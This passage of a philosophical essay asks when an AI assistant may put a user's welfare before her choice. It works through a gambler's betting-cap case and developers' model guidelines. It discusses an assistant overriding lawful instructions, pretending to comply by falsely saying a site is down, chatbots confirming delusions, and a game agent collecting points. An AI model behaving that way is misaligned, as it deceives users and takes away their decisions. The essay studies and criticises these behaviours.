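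Many people would say that the tutor should go ahead and that the conspiracy system should not. But the ratings could be the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Judging each life by the values the person would have in it, as Shogenji proposes, does not clearly separate the cases either, since the believer might be as pleased with his new life as the mathematician is with hers. The designers need a view about which changes are good for people, or at least which ways of changing people are acceptable.

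People formed adaptive preferences long before there were computers. No one else gained when the fox stopped wanting the grapes, but a company that measures success by satisfaction gains when its users become easier to satisfy. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants it has helped to induce. The experiments on flattery show this on a small scale. A single conversation made people surer that they were right, and they rated the chatbot more highly for it, though the researchers measured both effects soon afterwards and did not establish how long they lasted.

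### Reflection

Alice's satisfaction would be better evidence of her good if it survived careful reflection. She could look back at how she stopped worrying about her health, find out how the developers trained the assistant, and ask her doctor how the fast food was affecting her. If she still endorsed the change, it would be more plausible that she had simply decided to enjoy her food. Edelman and colleagues similarly want AI systems to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those that result from pressure or manipulation.

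How much we can learn from a person's endorsement depends on where she gets her information. Many of the users who believed in conspiracies against them had reflected at length. They repeatedly asked the chatbot whether they were crazy, and each time it reassured them that they were not. We learn almost nothing more from such reflection than from a thumbs-up, because the system that produced the belief also supplied the evidence for it. Talking to a friend or doctor, or getting a night's sleep, would have tested the belief better.

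Independent information still would not settle every case. Derek may want to become a poet after thinking hard about it, then think just as hard ten years later and wish he had done something else. He has since learned something about what a poet's life is like, which favours his later view. But he has also become a different sort of person, and he knew at the start that he might be unhappy and didn't consider that decisive.

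Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite such cases, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This is true, but people who help a friend well have often known her for years. They can see how she is doing after taking their advice, and they have some idea of their own about what is good for her. A system that learns only from her clicks and ratings lacks both.

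## When may an AI system put a person's welfare before her choice?

Even if an AI assistant could reliably identify what is good for a person, its designers would still have to decide when it may pursue that good against her wishes. Suppose Nadia, who bets on football, has an AI assistant that manages her accounts. At noon she tells it to cap her betting at $100 for the week. By 1 a.m. she has lost the $100, and she tells the assistant to lift the cap so she can bet another $400. She gives no reason for either instruction.

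### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, listed six things with which designers could align an AI system. He was thinking mainly of one person using one AI agent, so the list fits Nadia's case well:

| Target | What the assistant does | At 1 a.m. | Authority this gives Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Lifts the cap | A right to decide |
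| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Lifts the cap, unless she meant it to hold at night | A right to decide |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Depends on which behaviour counts | Constitutive or evidential, depending on why designers follow her behaviour |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Keeps the cap if the facts would change her mind | Constitutive, but it belongs to an improved Nadia |
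| Well-being | What is objectively best for her | Keeps the cap if more betting would harm her | Evidential at most |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Depends on the values | Whatever those values allow |

Few designers want an AI system to obey instructions literally, as in the first row. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. In the computer game CoastRunners, an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles collecting points and never finished. Nadia's words are clear enough, but her two instructions conflict. People usually assume that a later instruction replaces an earlier one, as when a diner changes her order. That assumption is least safe for instructions like a spending cap, which people often set to restrain themselves later.

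To follow Nadia's intentions, the assistant would have to know why she set the cap. If she set it as part of a budget, she is now revising that budget. If she set it to protect herself from what she does late at night, she meant it to stop requests like this one.

Her behaviour is a less useful guide, because a program that counted her late-night bets would lift the cap, while one that counted how often she sets caps would keep it. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither option above the other because she has chosen both. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences deserve any authority here, since ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience can lead people to choose things that harm them.

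Better information might change Nadia's mind if she thinks eight losses in a row mean a win is due. But she may know the odds and want to bet anyway. Gabriel cites Hume for the view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including a self-destructive one.

Gabriel is more sympathetic to well-being as a target. He thinks people disagree about it less than philosophers' debates suggest, since most accept that health, security, shelter and relationships are part of it. That agreement is enough to conclude that gambling away the rent is bad for a person, but not to settle whether Nadia would be worse off for spending $400 she can afford on an exciting night. Gabriel also suggests, as a rough limit on acceptable AI, that it should not damage people's interests. Read strictly, this limit would stop an assistant from ordering cigarettes for a smoker who knows the risks.

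Gabriel ends up favouring values, partly because moral principles can combine a person's own directions with limits on them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. An assistant that followed it would lift Nadia's cap, but might not if the $400 was her children's food money. Keeping the cap would then protect the children, so it would not be paternalistic. The difficulty is deciding who chooses the principles. Gabriel thinks designers should look for a fair way of choosing them that people with different moral beliefs could accept, instead of trying to identify the true morality and build it in.

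Well-being is the only target that gives the assistant no reason to stop when Nadia objects, except any distress her objection reveals. If she has a right to decide, a designer who aims at her well-being has to add a separate requirement to respect that right.

### From a bad bet to permission to stop it

Even if betting another $400 would be bad for Nadia, and her wanting to do it doesn't make it good for her, it doesn't follow that the assistant may keep the cap. That would follow only if anyone who knows what is better for a person may impose it on her. But her neighbour might know everything the assistant knows, and he would still have no right to lock her out of her account. Bob's doctor wasn't entitled to impose her judgment on him either, though she may well have been right about the feeding tube.

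Constitutive authority does not protect anyone from interference either. If Nadia would keep the cap once informed, someone who locked her account might be serving her good by her own standard, but he would still be overriding her. Clara's parents would also be overriding her if they turned down the orchestra on her behalf.

Philosophers have mostly held that whether others may override a person's choice depends on how well she made it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is not enough to justify compelling her. But he allowed a bystander to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

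The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). On the view he called soft paternalism, others may stop a person from harming herself only if her choice is not substantially voluntary, or if they need to stop her briefly to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists think others may sometimes stop her even when her choice is fully voluntary. If Nadia is drunk, or someone has sold her a fake tip about a fixed match, a soft paternalist could approve of keeping the cap for now. Only a hard paternalist could approve of keeping it if she is sober and knows the odds.

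Soft paternalism is much easier to defend than hard paternalism because it gives effect to what the person herself would choose. But it becomes hard paternalism if we treat the badness of a choice as proof that it was not voluntary. Feinberg made this mistake harder to avoid by requiring more evidence of voluntariness when the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. His requirement is sensible, since a person who wants to give away her house should be asked more questions than one who wants to give away a chair. But the assistant needs some evidence about Nadia's state of mind besides the size of the bet. For example, she might mention that she has been drinking or say something false about the odds. The late hour is weak evidence, because she may be a nurse who has just finished her shift.

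### Comply, inform, ask, delay or refuse

The assistant has several options besides obeying or refusing. Lifting the cap at once respects what Nadia has just said, but if she set the cap to protect herself at night, lifting it removes the protection at the only time she needed it.

Informing her interferes very little with her choice. The assistant could mention that she set the cap thirteen hours ago and has already lost $100, and leave the decision to her. Its choice of facts can put pressure on her, though. Her total losses this year are relevant, but showing her a photograph of her children would be manipulation. Information also does little to help someone who already knows how much she has lost and is betting because of those losses.

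The assistant does not know the purpose of the cap, but it can ask Nadia. "Did you want this to hold on nights like tonight?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because she can answer it by remembering what she meant at noon. Her answer may still be unreliable, since she has to give it in the state of mind that led to the request. Asking too many questions would also obstruct her.

A delay gives her time to reconsider, and Feinberg's soft paternalist would recommend it when nobody can tell how voluntary her choice is. An hour's wait is a minor nuisance if the match is tomorrow, but if the match starts in ten minutes, the wait amounts to refusing her bet.

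Suppose the assistant cares only about Nadia's welfare. Let p be the probability that she would regret an immediate bet, L the harm if she does, and c the cost of a pointless delay. If waiting reliably prevents the regretted bets, delaying is better whenever

pL > (1 − p)c.

If L is ten times c, this is true for any p above 1/11. So an assistant that was 90 per cent sure Nadia would have no regrets would still make her wait. The same calculation would justify making her wait before resigning from her job, proposing marriage or making most angry phone calls. The assistant might be right about her welfare every time, but she could reasonably object to living like that. A person's right to decide includes being free to act on most of her decisions when she makes them.

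How serious a refusal is depends on what Nadia can do without the assistant. If she can lift the cap on the betting site herself in two minutes, the refusal is an inconvenience, but if the assistant holds the only password, it has locked her out of her own account. Nadia's right to decide does not oblige anyone to help her, so a friend may decline to drive her to a casino. But the friend is deciding how to spend his own evening, whereas the assistant controls the account only because Nadia gave it access. A company could still sell assistants that never lift betting caps at night, provided it tells customers beforehand.

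Pretending to comply is worse than any of these. If the assistant falsely claims that the site is down, Nadia loses both her decision and the chance to object. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tests 15 language models for a related fault in office work, "silent instruction overrides" of a business user's clear and lawful orders.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training them. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that to be helpful, Claude should attend to what a user is asking for, her deeper goals and her unstated standards. Claude should also respect her "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview" and give weight to her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If she wants a fault in her code fixed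 in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can say so but should try to do it her way.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as adults "capable of determining what is good for them". Taken alone, that phrase could mean that users have either evidential or constitutive authority. The rest of the document fits better with the view that people have a right to decide and are usually good judges, since Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a user's immediate interests can conflict with her flourishing. They also say that Claude should encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection, which appeals to informed preferences. So they draw on several of Gabriel's targets and leave Claude to balance them.

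In Nadia's case, these rules seem to favour mentioning the noon cap and then lifting it. If she did this every week and was falling into debt, the warning against "enabling unhealthy patterns" would count for more. But Askell and Carlsmith also describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and they do not say at what point repeated losses should change the answer. They are firmer about honesty. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must not secretly do worse work or pretend to have done its best, which rules out the story about the site being down.

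OpenAI gives its models less room to act on their own view of what is good. In March 2026 it said that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow a chain of command that runs from the company to developers and then users. In October it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions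 don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that comes close to Nadia's case. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think, and it can raise such points with her, for example that she might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

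This is a good answer to anyone who would keep the cap because an informed Nadia would want it kept. But Nadia herself gave an instruction at noon, so an assistant that kept the cap would not be relying only on a prediction of what she would want if informed. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Nearly everyone knows the feeling of regretting an email, but fewer people would agree about whether Nadia should place her bet.

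Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Such a ranking would prevent an assistant from fighting Nadia for control of her account. It doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow her noon instruction or her later one, since a human gave both.

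### Training for long-term well-being

Some researchers think developers should train AI systems to improve people's lives. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on immediate ratings favours whatever pleases people at once, even where repeated use may weaken their skills or relationships. They cite a year-long study in which AI at first made cancer specialists more productive, but their expertise gradually declined.

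Denton and colleagues also warn against easy substitutes for welfare. When companies that recommend videos or posts began to optimise for "long-term value" instead of clicks, they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. A betting company could score very well on that measure with a customer whose gambling was ruining her.

More specifically, *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one optional mode that they have trained and tested for long-term well-being. For example, a user may keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply on any one evening, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship. Developers could therefore compare whole conversations by how they turned out, or contact willing users days or weeks later to ask about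 regret, clarity and progress towards their goals.

This is hard to measure for betting. Regret depends partly on luck, so if Nadia stakes the $400 and wins, she will probably report no regret, however unwise the bet was. Averaging over many users would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not show whether Nadia values the excitement more than the money she loses on average.

The proposals can reasonably be defended against the charge of paternalism because they rely on the user's consent. Under Anderson and colleagues' plan, a user could choose a "concierge" that carries out tasks, a "collaborator" that thinks with her or a "coach" that challenges her. The coach would briefly explain its objections, citing the evidence or her stated goals, and she could override it or change modes at any time. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader programme of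 building AI that supports human flourishing. It distinguishes "consented guidance", where a person authorises a system to help her act on her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces those goals.

Consent makes a difference. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child sweets, and also to a therapist or mentor who tells people things they don't want to hear. The therapist is a better model than the parent for software that adults use, because a child didn't choose the parent. The therapist's clients come to her for honest criticism and can leave, so they have little reason to call her paternalistic when she disagrees with them.

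Consent is harder to combine with reversibility. Suppose Nadia chose the coach at noon. If she can switch to the concierge at 1 a.m., the coach can only warn her. If she cannot, the mode is no longer reversible when she most wants to reverse it. Anderson and colleagues would let her switch, which protects her right to decide but limits how much the coach can help with the choices people later regret.

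A better solution would be to let her decide at noon how hard the cap should be to lift. She could say, "If I ask you to change this tonight, wait until morning." The assistant would then be acting on her authority if it refused at 1 a.m. In Homer, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him when he begs to be freed. The crew can justify leaving him tied up by that order, without a theory of his welfare.

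One objection is that Nadia has the same right to decide at 1 a.m. as she had at noon, and is now using it to cancel the arrangement. She probably should be able to cancel some arrangements. Mill denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all of it. But a cap that holds until morning takes away very little of Nadia's freedom, and she foresaw the request it was meant to stop. It should still have exceptions for things she did not foresee, just as the crew should have untied Odysseus if the ship had caught fire.

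Anderson and colleagues admit that letting people choose a mode does not remove all paternalism, because companies can steer them through defaults and labels. If a company calls one mode "healthy" and another "basic", few people will feel free to choose the second. Denton and colleagues raise the problem of paternalism without solving it, but they ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and by which values, so Nadia would at least know what she was agreeing to.

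### When she wants something other than her own good

Suppose instead that Nadia set the cap to save money for her brother's rent, even though she believes, correctly, that a holiday would do her more good. An assistant that aimed at its user's well-being would try to persuade Nadia to take the holiday, and would keep sending Ruth architecture jobs while she was trying to look after her son.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, explains what would be wrong with putting a person's welfare before her choice. Most moral theories that give weight to each person by promoting something on her behalf promote her well-being. Sobel argues that this leaves out too much of what people care about, such as saving 10,000 acres of rain forest.

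Sobel therefore proposes an "autonomy principle", under which each person decides where to direct the weight that morality gives her, provided that she is informed and understands how others will combine it with everyone else's. She may direct it to her own well-being, her brother's rent or the rain forest. Sobel compares someone who insists on promoting her well-being to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health did not matter, and brings ice cream. The waiter can truthfully say that the customer told him she wanted ice cream, but she never agreed to let him act on that preference.

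Sobel does not let people decide how much weight they get, since anyone could then demand that her wishes always win. A further problem comes from T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care more about the monument than about food, but he doesn't have the same claim to other people's help with it. Sobel answers that someone who redirects a fixed share asks nothing extra of others. This answer works for an assistant, whose time and budget for Nadia are roughly fixed whether she uses them for a holiday or for her brother. It works less well when people gave someone a larger share because she was hungry and she then wants to spend it on a monument.

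The principle supports following Nadia's plan for the rent money even if another plan would be better for her. It doesn't settle what to do at 1 a.m., because Sobel gives control to an informed person and Nadia may not be informed then. It also differs from pragmatic subjectivism, which would give the rent no weight on Nadia's behalf because she doesn't see it as good for herself.

### Who shaped the choice?

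Suppose the betting company sent Nadia a free bet at 12:50 a.m. that expires at 1:30. The company chose the time because its records show that she bets most when she is tired. If the assistant simply does what she says, it completes the company's plan. Strict deference is therefore not neutral between Nadia and the people who influence her. Gabriel similarly argues that when people have adapted to deprivation and ask for too little, a system that follows their preferences can entrench the injustice that produced those preferences. Sometimes the influence comes from the assistant itself, as with the users whose delusions a chatbot confirmed.

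These are good reasons to reject a policy of always deferring to a person's choices, but they only weakly support overriding anyone. Other people shape every choice to some extent. Nadia may have learned to love football from her father, and nobody would keep her from a match for that reason. The free bet is suspicious because the company exploits her tiredness and would probably prefer her not to know it. The assistant could tell her how the company timed the offer, or hold back such offers at night if she has agreed to that. If she still wants to bet once she knows, the company's influence is a much weaker reason to doubt that the choice is hers.

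Overriding her would also give power to another company. The assistant's developer decides when it will refuse, and the developer has its own interests, such as keeping subscribers, avoiding bad publicity or perhaps selling advertising to bookmakers. Its rule would affect every customer who makes a similar request, whereas a meddling neighbour affects only Nadia. Laukkonen and colleagues note that more than a billion people use AI systems each month, and want many bodies to oversee these systems so that no single institution controls what counts as flourishing. OpenAI similarly defends its chain of command by saying that it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

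But always lifting the cap would affect just as many people, including some who set it because they cannot trust themselves late at night. A developer has to choose what the assistant does when people have left no instructions, so it cannot avoid influencing them to some degree. It can reduce that influence by having the assistant ask, when Nadia first sets the cap at noon, whether the cap should still hold if she changes her mind during the night. Most people could answer that in a few seconds, without a theory of welfare.
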